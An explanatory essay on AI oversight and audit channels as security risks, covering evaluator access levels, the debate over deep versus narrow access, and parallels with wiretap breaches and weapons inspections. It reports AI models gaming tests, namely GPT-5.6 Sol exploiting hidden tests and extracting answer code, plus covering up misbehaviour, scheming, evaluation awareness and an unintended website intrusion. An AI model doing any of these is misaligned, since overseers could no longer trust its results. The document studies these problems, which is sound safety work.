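# Oversight and audit channels as attack surfaces in AI

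## What oversight channels are and how they can be misused

An oversight channel is any route by which someone outside an AI system's normal operation observes the system, tests it or receives reports about it. Examples include a company's log of its chatbot's conversations and the account an outside laboratory uses to test a model before release. In computer security, a system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to enter it, take something from it or change it. Oversight channels add to that surface because anyone who steals an auditor's password can usually use the auditor's access to the model.

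The systems in question are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. A model stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to the models' answers, so outsiders depend on the company for any access beyond what a paying customer gets.

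The most important outsiders here are third-party evaluators, organisations separate from the developer that test a model or review the developer's safety work. METR, an American nonprofit, measures how large a task a model can complete by itself. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals of their own, and Irregular tests models' hacking skills. Governments do similar work. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the British defence think tank RUSI. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, expects outside assessors to confirm safety claims, bring independent methods and supply expertise.

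How much access external evaluators need is unsettled. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

### Five kinds of channel

Monitoring and logs belong to the developer, or to the business that runs the model for its customers. They cover users' questions and the model's replies, and often the chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). Developers also monitor the models their own staff use. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it counted the company's extensive internal monitoring as a good sign because it had revealed incidents. In October METR argued that developers should treat such tools as security-critical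 infrastructure, now that AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

Whoever notices that something has gone wrong sends an incident report to a developer, a regulator or the public, and each recipient then holds a copy. A useful report has to explain which control failed and how, and the first version may well arrive before anyone has finished the repairs. Hurel and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for publicly reporting the misuse of AI models.

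An audit interface lets an evaluator's software send test questions to a model and receive answers, sometimes with numerical scores. The developer runs the interface, and the evaluator holds a key to it. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommends such interfaces to reduce the security risk of giving researchers access. Specialists use the term "structured access" for arrangements that let people study a model through a controlled interface without receiving its weights.

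Deeper access can include the model's internals: the weights, the activations (the numbers inside the network while it processes an input) and the gradients (how a small change to each weight would affect the result). The developer has all of these. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full access of this kind on a closed model.

The last kind of channel is the evaluation harness, the software and environment that give a model test tasks and score it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists prompts, tools, memory, control logic and retries among the parts of a harness. The evaluator usually holds the harness, though the developer may supply parts of it. The harness contains the tasks, records of what the model did and any passwords the model's tools require. Unlike a log, a harness is something the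 model can act on, and this difference matters for security.

### Four kinds of misuse

Surveillance means using a channel to learn about the people whose data passes through it. For example, an auditor checking whether a lending system discriminates may need personal data about applicants, as NTIA notes. Anyone else who gets into the audit files can read that data too.

Model extraction means using a model's answers to recover its parameters or build a working imitation of it. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have queried OpenAI's models on a large scale to train a competing model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

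Denial of service means stopping a system, or the oversight of it, from working. In May 2026, METR caused its own denial of service by switching off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far an attack had reached.

Manipulation means changing how a system behaves. An attacker with permission to fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) could plant a backdoor that makes it misbehave when given a secret cue. Hurel and colleagues distinguish this from a jailbreak, in which a user words a request to get around the model's safety training. Manipulation persists and affects every later user, whereas a jailbreak doesn't change the model and ends with the session.

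The published work covers these four unevenly. Hurel and colleagues base their framework, which includes a matrix rating types of access against types of risk, on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The framework has categories for theft, reconstruction, manipulation, jailbreaks, leaks, stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose, but none for spying on users or denial of service. The study examines what developers stand to lose when they let evaluators in, so it understandably leaves out much of what an ordinary user might worry about.

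### How much an evaluator sees

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, AL1 to AL3, also known as black-box, grey-box and white-box. Each level covers what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it and how long the work may take. In the table, logits are the raw scores a language model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and log-probabilities are those scores converted to a probability scale.

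| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query the model, its earlier versions and versions without safety training; read the chain of thought; switch safety filters on and off | The standing instructions given to the model, topics excluded from training, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 working days |
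| AL2, grey-box | All of AL1; see log-probabilities and the filters' responses; change how the model picks tokens; fine-tune it on any data | All of AL1; tool configurations and detailed test methods | At least 20 working days |
| AL3, white-box | All of AL2; see and change activations, gradients and logits; fine-tune towards a custom objective; inspect the filters directly | All of AL2; a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, staff access rules | More than 20 working days |

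Even AL1 gives evaluators much more access than a customer gets, so the name "black-box" is slightly misleading. In practice, evaluators also get less access than the table describes. For example, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The labels do not have fixed meanings. Hurel and colleagues borrow them but place the raw chain of thought at AL2, and their AL3 includes full access to the weights. Charnock and colleagues stress that an evaluator can use some white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Two people who both favour "AL3 access" may therefore disagree about whether the weights should ever leave those servers.

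### Attack, accident and misbehaviour

Oversight channels can fail without being attacked. Hurel and colleagues distinguish deliberate exploitation by people from unintended compromise, where a mistake exposes something with or without an adversary, and from misbehaviour by the model itself, caused by its training or design. These problems need different remedies. For example, a contract may deter a dishonest employee but will not fix a badly configured server.

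Real cases can be hard to classify as accidents or misbehaviour. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 a configuration error at Irregular connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and an OpenAI model broke into a real website it mistook for part of the exercise. The connection was an accident, but whether the break-in counts as misbehaviour is less clear, because the model had been told it was offline and instructed to attack a target with the same name as the website.

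Hurel and colleagues name states and competitors as the deliberate attackers most likely to steal a model, both of which could use a copy. They associate stolen credentials mainly with states and criminals. They link insiders to manipulation and the theft of know-how, and an insider need not work for the developer. Charnock and colleagues raise the possibility that a malicious evaluator could use a model that lacks safety training to help with a cyberattack. They also describe how an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry one firm's methods to another.

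An outsider who breaks into an evaluator can use the access the developer has already granted it, without breaching the developer's own defences. The evaluator METR believes that the attackers who probed its systems in May wanted money and may have been looking for a way into frontier models (METR, 2026).

### One evaluation, from contract to report

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows where developers and evaluators exchange sensitive material. It began with a non-disclosure agreement, which METR describes only as standard, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes sample clauses from contracts with pre-release testers. Those clauses make the unreleased model, its outputs, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the contract confidential.

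The first secret an outside assessor learns is that a new model exists and is ready for testing. To protect that secret, METR staff give each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and by default call its maker the playful-panda lab, even when both speakers know which company they mean (METR, 2026). OpenAI offers to pay its assessors regardless of what they find, while METR, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, accepts no payment for this work but does take free access and tokens from the companies.

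Auditors may also hold keys to the models they test. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of the model, its raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. METR sorts the data and credentials it holds into four classes of sensitivity, and keys like these fall into the second highest. A thief who copied one could use an unreleased model, possibly with its safeguards off, until somebody noticed.

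OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its harness, updated answers to METR's risk questionnaire, scores from other benchmarks and accounts of incidents inside the company. METR puts internal incidents in its highest class, alongside training methods and release dates. METR (2025) had deeper access when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report. It received existing internal documents, some of them unredacted, along with written answers and interviews with key employees. Evaluators can still remember what they heard in interviews after their passwords expire.

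During the tests, METR and OpenAI each receive sensitive material from the other. METR sends its tasks to OpenAI's servers as prompts, and a private test loses much of its value if its contents later appear in training data. OpenAI says it offers testers "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it keeps no copy of the exchange. METR keeps the model's outputs, which only the researchers on that evaluation may see.

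GPT-5.6 Sol also took information it had not been given. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal details of the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this estimate depended heavily on how cheating was counted. It was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement.

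OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says that it didn't change any conclusions or soften any wording as a result, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material. It also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not rely on the exercise as formal oversight.

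The public receives even less information. UK AISI points to work by its Canadian counterpart on "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their method but withhold details that could help an attacker, such as successful jailbreaks or test questions about biological weapons. The US government had its own channel. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the government the model's capabilities before launch and then, at the government's request, began the launch with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials.

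After publication, someone still has to cancel the access keys and decide what happens to the transcripts. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically and contracts that require the destruction of data, because someone could still get in through a forgotten account.

### Three views on access

Supporters of outside oversight disagree about how much access to a system overseers should have. Some argue that evaluators need deep access, including to the model's internals, because shallower tests miss dangers and existing safeguards can contain the added risk. Others would keep access narrow because each additional access route or person with access gives attackers another target. A third group wants to redesign access so that an overseer learns the answer to an agreed question and as little else as possible.

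## The case for deep access by outside evaluators

Most of the argument for deep access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than send questions and read the answers. While lobbying over the AI Act in 2021, Google had told the European Union that testing a system's inputs and outputs would always verify it better than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated and compare a black-box audit to judging software without reading or changing its code.

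### What black-box tests miss

An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a model might receive, so testing can prove that a fault exists but not that the model has none. The problem is worst for faults that ordinary questions never trigger, such as backdoors. The auditor's choice of questions can also skew the result, and a developer who knows the questions in advance can fix those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself is little help, because models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

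Gradients let an auditor calculate which changes to an input will push a model towards failure, while a black-box tester has to rely largely on trial and error. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, by using gradients on an open model and then found that the attacks also worked on the closed ones. Casper and colleagues conclude that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones. An auditor with access to the real model could develop such attacks on it directly.

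An auditor with access to a model's activations can look for evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose the worry is that the model panders to its users' politics. Reading its replies to conservatives and liberals might reveal pandering but can't rule it out. The auditor could instead train a simple classifier to predict each user's politics from the activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the difference, which is much better evidence against pandering than many even-handed replies would be. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and still developing.

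Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge often survives. By 2024, several research groups had almost entirely undone a model's safety training by fine-tuning the model on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can therefore find out what someone who stole it could do with it.

The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results. This is its most ordinary proposal and possibly its most useful. Researchers who examined widely used public training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Auditors can learn from internal test results what the developer has already tested, and having working code saves them weeks or months of configuring their own.

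### False negatives and levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, restate the case in terms of false negatives, which are dangerous capabilities that tests miss. A developer who trusts such a test may release a model it would otherwise have held back. Better access can also prevent false alarms. For example, an evaluator who sees log-probabilities can read how likely the model was to give each answer, instead of repeating the question and counting answers. This makes the estimate more precise for the same number of queries, which matters when an evaluator has the model for only a week.

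They suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little systemic risk, and AL2 for releases with a significant jump in capability. AL3 might suit a step-change in capability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies today. They also doubt that a developer can make up for shallow access by providing more documents. Some backdoors would remain very hard to find from outside even if the evaluator had the full training dataset.

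In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) start instead by asking how much a reader should trust an auditor's conclusion. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched a nonprofit called AVERI alongside the paper to press for independent audits (Fortune, 2026). The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) rate the audit of a whole company, whereas Charnock's AL1 to AL3 rate access for evaluating a model. The paper stresses that its cost estimates are rough.

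| Level | Length and typical access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, chain of thought, logits, a little internal information | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal safety documents, past incidents, interviews across the company | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
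| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent audit teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

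Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but guessed that with heavy investment AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

The third column extends the 2024 argument, in which Casper and colleagues worried mostly about models with hidden faults. An auditor at AAL-1 also has to take the company largely at its word, and cannot find out by questioning one model that the company has trained another without disclosing it.

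### Why testing the final version may come too late

Until recently, evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research objects that they could miss scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. According to its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses carefully when to scheme and nobody can follow its reasoning. An earlier version of the model might still scheme clumsily or reason about it openly, before further training hides the signs.

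Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to test versions of the model from partway through training, inspect the training data and review the developer's decisions along the way. Reviewing decisions matters when, for example, a developer notices alarming passages in a model's reasoning and adds training examples with more pleasant reasoning. Doing so once may be sensible, but after enough rounds it becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its thoughts. Only a record of the decisions would show how many rounds there had been.

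This argument rests on plausibility. Apollo Research thinks scheming is probably easier to spot during training, but is "very uncertain" about this. It also says that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside an experiment, so it isn't clear how to test for one even with perfect access.

By September, supporters of deep access could cite real incidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught recent incidents, including one involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Companies use their models internally long before release, and a misaligned model might tamper with its successor during that time. Safety also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff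 respond to warnings, which evaluators can't learn by testing the model alone.

The timing of tests matters even if models don't scheme. UK AISI favours testing at intervals throughout a model's life, including after release, when a new tool or fine-tuning service can change what the model can do. More than 100 people have asked every frontier company to embed outside evaluators by signing AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

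### What the EU's code of practice asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to making this view a rule. Charnock and colleagues report that, under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. For monitoring after release, companies must give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety measures, and those versions' chains of thought. Where the risk and the evaluation method require it, evaluators should also get the model's standing instructions, training data, test sets and earlier results.

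"Appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, but the code doesn't specify which kinds of access fall under each or when a company has to go beyond best practice. Charnock and colleagues match the three terms to AL1, AL2 and AL3 but concede that others may read the code differently. Their version of the minimum rests partly on the inference that if evaluators must have the less restricted versions after release, they should have them before release too, since the risks and costs are probably similar. Even on this fairly demanding reading, a company could meet the minimum without letting an outsider see any of the model's internals.

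Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, notes that the code provides for more access for a company's own evaluators than for outside ones. For the company's evaluators, "adequate access" includes activations, gradients and logits where appropriate. Apollo Research proposes that outsiders get whatever access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it or that something else would work as well. It also wants official guidelines to define state-of-the-art access.

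In practice, outside evaluators have had limited time and access. Those who evaluated Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, names METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as evaluators that lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

### The answer to the security objection

None of these writers denies that access creates risk. Charnock and colleagues accept that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model, and that an evaluator's notes on weak safeguards would help an attacker. They think companies can "likely" manage these risks with tools other industries already use, such as escorts for visitors and logs of every file an evaluator opens.

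The main technical safeguard is an interface that leaves the weights on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the auditor can run any analysis through it. In one variant, the auditor writes and debugs tests on a mock model, then submits them for the developer to run on the real one. Some other internal values may be enough to reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process for developers to contest particular requests. They also say that nobody has yet worked out how to build an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure at the same time.

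If an interface is too limiting, auditors can examine the model on site. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Brundage and colleagues borrow an idea from company mergers, where a separate "clean team" studies confidential files in an isolated environment and takes no part in decisions that could create a conflict of interest. They also propose giving auditors monitored devices and dividing an audit so that different people see different parts.

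Apollo Research is more candid about the limits of such measures. Some secrets are valuable only in bulk, such as training data or thousands of chains of thought, and a tight egress limit (a cap on how much data can leave the developer's machines) makes stealing them impractical. Others, such as a model's architecture or a training trick, fit into a few sentences, and once an evaluator has learned them, little besides a non-disclosure agreement protects them. Apollo therefore suggests starting with access to old training runs, or to the small slice of training data used between two model versions that behave differently.

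Casper and colleagues reply that a developer's own employees may be the greater danger, since they regularly move between AI companies and take what they know with them. This is a fair point about know-how but a weaker one about the model itself, because every new person or organisation with access adds to the risk that staff already pose. The comparison with financial auditing has a similar limit, because someone who steals a model's weights can run the model, while stolen accounts don't let a thief run the company.

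Supporters of deep access also think that refusing it is dangerous. A shallow audit can be worse than none if it makes regulators and the public less vigilant, and Casper and colleagues warn that black-box audits could become the legal norm simply because they came first. They add that developers have reasons besides security to keep auditors out, including embarrassment and legal liability. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors, like financial auditors, to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. Apollo Research says developers won't open their training runs to outsiders who lack the expertise to study them, but outsiders can't gain that expertise without seeing training runs.

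### How often deeper access has changed a result

Few measurements have been published, and the clearest are of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. A model with this ability could pass a test by behaving well only when it suspects one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, reported evaluation awareness rates of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models, according to a summary of the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025).

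Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to measure how suspecting a test affects the model's behaviour. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with an ordinary account couldn't have run this experiment. It required the ability to edit the model's reasoning, but not access to weights or activations, so the best quantitative evidence for deep access supports a fairly modest form of it.

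Anthropic used model internals in its work on Mythos Preview. The model's output mentioned that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time, while its activations suggested unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. With a newer tool that translates activations into text, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in 16% of cases. When it suppressed the internal signals linked to awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. Someone reading only the transcripts would have missed most of this. But Anthropic is the developer, so the case shows the value of white-box methods without showing that an outsider would have caught something the company had overlooked. Apollo Research doesn't report that any of these findings changed a decision to release a model.

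Open models, whose weights anyone can download, provide more evidence. Charnock and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers who could alter a model's internals uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. They also mention that OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, and details of how the filters worked, to help find weaknesses. They give no figure for how much the extra access helped.

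The three main papers are not independent of one another, since Casper is an author of all of them. Staff of AVERI, METR and Apollo Research, who could expect to receive the access, also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Still, outside cases are scarce partly because of the disputed policy itself, since evaluators can't publish results from access they don't get. OpenAI may provide the first case. In November it agreed to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a four-month project that gives a team of six access to agreed parts of the company's work.

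## The case for keeping access narrow

Supporters of narrow access can accept that deeper tests find more faults, but they object that access built for an overseer also works for an attacker who steals a password, recruits an insider or breaks into the overseer's computers. Telephone companies have long faced this problem because governments have required them to build wiretapping into their networks.

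### Wiretap systems in the wrong hands

In an ordinary wiretap, the police take a warrant to the phone company, which sets its switches (the computers that connect calls) to copy a customer's conversations to a police line. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs how intruders took over this function at Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. In August 2004, they installed software that sent copies of calls to mobile phones they controlled. They tapped about 100 people, including the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy.

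Vodafone had not bought the wiretapping package from Ericsson, which made its switches, but a software upgrade in 2003 installed part of it anyway. The upgrade left out the program in which staff enter each warrant. When both parts are installed, an auditor can compare the taps that staff requested with the taps that are running, and any extra tap is suspicious. Without the warrant program, Vodafone had software that could tap phones but lacked the records normally used to check who was using it.

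Vodafone discovered the intrusion by luck, after the intruders updated their software in January 2005 and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson investigated the fault and reported the unauthorised software in March. Vodafone removed it at once, which probably warned the intruders. It also lost evidence by wiping access logs during an upgrade and destroying visitor books on schedule. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million, but when Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote about the case, nobody had established who was responsible.

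The intruders were skilled enough to write the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code for an obscure system, and they may have had help from inside. But they didn't have to invent a way to copy calls secretly, because Ericsson had already built one. Spinellis relays two American computer scientists' readings of the case in a blog post, *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (2007). Matt Blaze took it as evidence that wiretap interfaces become inviting targets. Steven Bellovin agreed but also stressed logging and procedure, which Spinellis found severely lacking at Vodafone. The case therefore supports both building fewer such interfaces and guarding them better.

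A much larger intrusion came to light in November 2024, when the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), announced that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, stole customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. According to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026), the campaign reached hundreds of companies. At T-Mobile, which avoided a widespread breach, the head of cybersecurity and three colleagues expelled the hackers by cutting a cable in a data centre.

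The agencies' announcement supports the claim that the hackers copied material connected with court orders, which is narrower than the common story that Chinese spies listened in through police wiretaps. SC Media mentions reports that they compromised wiretap warrant requests at AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. Even without the calls, such requests could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the police suspect. The networks also had broader weaknesses. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the US government had heard four years earlier that these weaknesses created a "perilous" situation. Much of the damage might have happened even in a network with no wiretap system.

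In 2026, somebody breached the networks the FBI uses to manage wiretaps. The FBI concluded that the breach was a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The networks held data from electronic surveillance and personal details of people under investigation. Yet the FBI told Congress that the system was unclassified, according to Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026). Because the breach was in the FBI's own networks, even perfect security at a phone company could not have prevented it.

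### The general argument

Blaze and Bellovin later helped write the best-known general statement of the argument, *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). The paper responded to the FBI's director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, who wanted companies to be able to give the police encrypted messages and data. Its 15 authors are computer scientists and security experts, many of whom had opposed a similar American plan in 1997. They argued that nobody knew how to guarantee access for the police without creating serious risks for everyone else, though they didn't object to lawful surveillance itself.

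Their most important point is that if the police hold keys that open everything, a thief who steals those keys can open everything too. Security engineers would normally store such valuable keys offline or split them among several people, but the police wanted data quickly, which made both precautions impractical. An AI evaluator who has access to a model for only a week has a similar reason to want a key that works at any hour.

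Guaranteed access makes a system more complex, and therefore harder to secure. Each new feature can interact with existing ones in ways its designers didn't foresee, and features meant for secret use are hard to test openly. When the US National Security Agency examined telephone switches built to allow government wiretapping, it found security problems in every one submitted to it. Many services now delete encryption keys immediately after use so that a thief can't unlock old messages, but guaranteed access requires keeping a key that can unlock them.

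Abelson and colleagues also asked which governments would get access. If American and British police can demand it, China can make the same demand of any company that wants to operate there. Similarly, an AI developer that gives one government's testers a model without safeguards could find it harder to refuse other governments.

Supporters of regulated access usually reply that it has often worked. Comey said that he wanted a "front door", with court orders and clear legal rules, and that designing access in from the start was safer than improvising it later. Abelson and colleagues themselves count only "a small but troubling number of cases" in which attackers exploited weaknesses tied to the existing rules for phone companies. Police forces have used the systems built under those rules for decades, mostly without any known breach.

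This reply is partly convincing, but the number of known cases is only a minimum. The Athens intruders went unnoticed for about five months, and might have stayed hidden much longer if they hadn't disrupted text messaging. A low failure rate is also less reassuring when a single failure can expose a prime minister's calls.

The difference in scale supports the reply more clearly. *Keys under doormats* argued against a universal requirement that would have involved hundreds of thousands of software developers and thousands of police agencies. Abelson and colleagues considered phone companies better placed to manage the risks, because these companies use similar technology and are more likely to have the resources. A leading AI company with a handful of evaluators is closer to the phone companies' position. Failures at phone companies have been rare but severe, so there is reason to be cautious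 about each new access route, but hardly to refuse them all.

They also demanded that anyone who wants access first publish concrete technical requirements, so that outsiders can look for weaknesses and hidden costs before anyone builds anything. This demand also suits AI audits, where evaluators would specify which internals they need and for which test, instead of asking for "white-box access".

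### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

So far the danger has come from someone impersonating the overseer or stealing from it. In arms control, the inspected state may also fear that the overseer is working for an enemy state.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations set up UNSCOM to verify that Iraq was giving up its weapons of mass destruction. Meanwhile, the United States was secretly helping Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents try to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, draw on a 2018 study by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz to state that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The second claim is more serious and less certain. Coe and Vaynman are also more cautious about the first claim in their conclusion, where they write that the United States "reportedly" penetrated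 UNSCOM's monitoring.

The evidence for Iraq's fear is stronger. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed inspectors most at the sites where an inspection would have been most useful to an assassin. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam, so inspectors who questioned its staff about concealment could also learn about his security.

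Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials mistakenly took its obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold unjustified refusals against whoever makes them. The Iraqi case shows a difficulty with this, because the regime had a good reason for its obstruction but could hardly explain it without describing its own weak points.

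Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without this conflict between inspection and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their argument depends on their view that Washington mainly wanted to end the weapons programmes. If Washington wanted Saddam gone in any case, perfect inspections might not have prevented the war.

### When no level of monitoring works

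Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model to explain why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. One state might arm and the other wants to prevent it. In each round, the first state either keeps its promise or secretly tries to build weapons, and monitoring detects a secret attempt with probability *p*. Letting in inspectors raises *p*, but inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side in a war. A deal has to satisfy two inequalities:

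- *p* ≥ *L* (transparency): monitoring catches cheating often enough to deter it.
- *p* ≤ *H* (security): the inspecting state doesn't learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal.

If *L* is greater than *H*, no level of monitoring satisfies both states, so they reach no deal even though both would be better off with one.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose each round of peace gives the two states one unit of value to share, and a unit in the next round is worth 0.9 now. Lasting peace is then worth 10 units. A war would be worth 5 to the inspecting state and 3 to the inspected one, and would destroy the other 2. Each secret attempt to arm uses up 0.1 units and has a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, a war would be worth 8 to the newly armed state. Without inspections, the other state detects nothing until the weapons exist.

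Inspections also shift some of the value of a war from the inspected state to the inspecting one. Let that shift be *s* × *p*, so that *s* measures how revealing the inspections are. With these numbers, Coe and Vaynman's two conditions become:

- Transparency: 0.36 + 1.44*p* ≥ 0.80 + 0.18*sp*
- Security: 9 + 0.9*sp* ≤ 10

In the transparency condition, the left side is a cheating state's expected loss and the right side is its expected gain. In the security condition, the left side adds the current round's unit to what each state could get by openly breaking the deal. To break it, the inspecting state would attack using what it had learned, while the inspected state would expel the inspectors and arm. If the sum exceeds the 10 units available under peace, the deal can't give both states enough to stay in it.

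| How revealing inspections are | Lowest *p* that deters cheating | Highest *p* that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 1 | 35% | 100% | Yes, at any *p* from 35% upwards |
| *s* = 3 | 49% | 37% | No |

More revealing inspections lower the ceiling. In this example they also raise the floor, because a state weakened by inspections has more to gain from new weapons. If inspections revealed only whether the state was arming, *s* would be zero and a deal would always be possible. Coe and Vaynman prove that this holds beyond this example, however strong the temptation to cheat.

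They test the model on history. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build and are easy for spies to count, so nobody needed inspectors. These powers reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies, where inspection was necessary. Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and inspectors would have found out. In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept the same inspections at home. The two countries reached a deal in 1987 after narrowing what inspectors could see.

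Earlier scholars put more of the blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that politicians fight over inspections because inspections really are dangerous. Their historical cases fit this explanation, but they chose the cases themselves.

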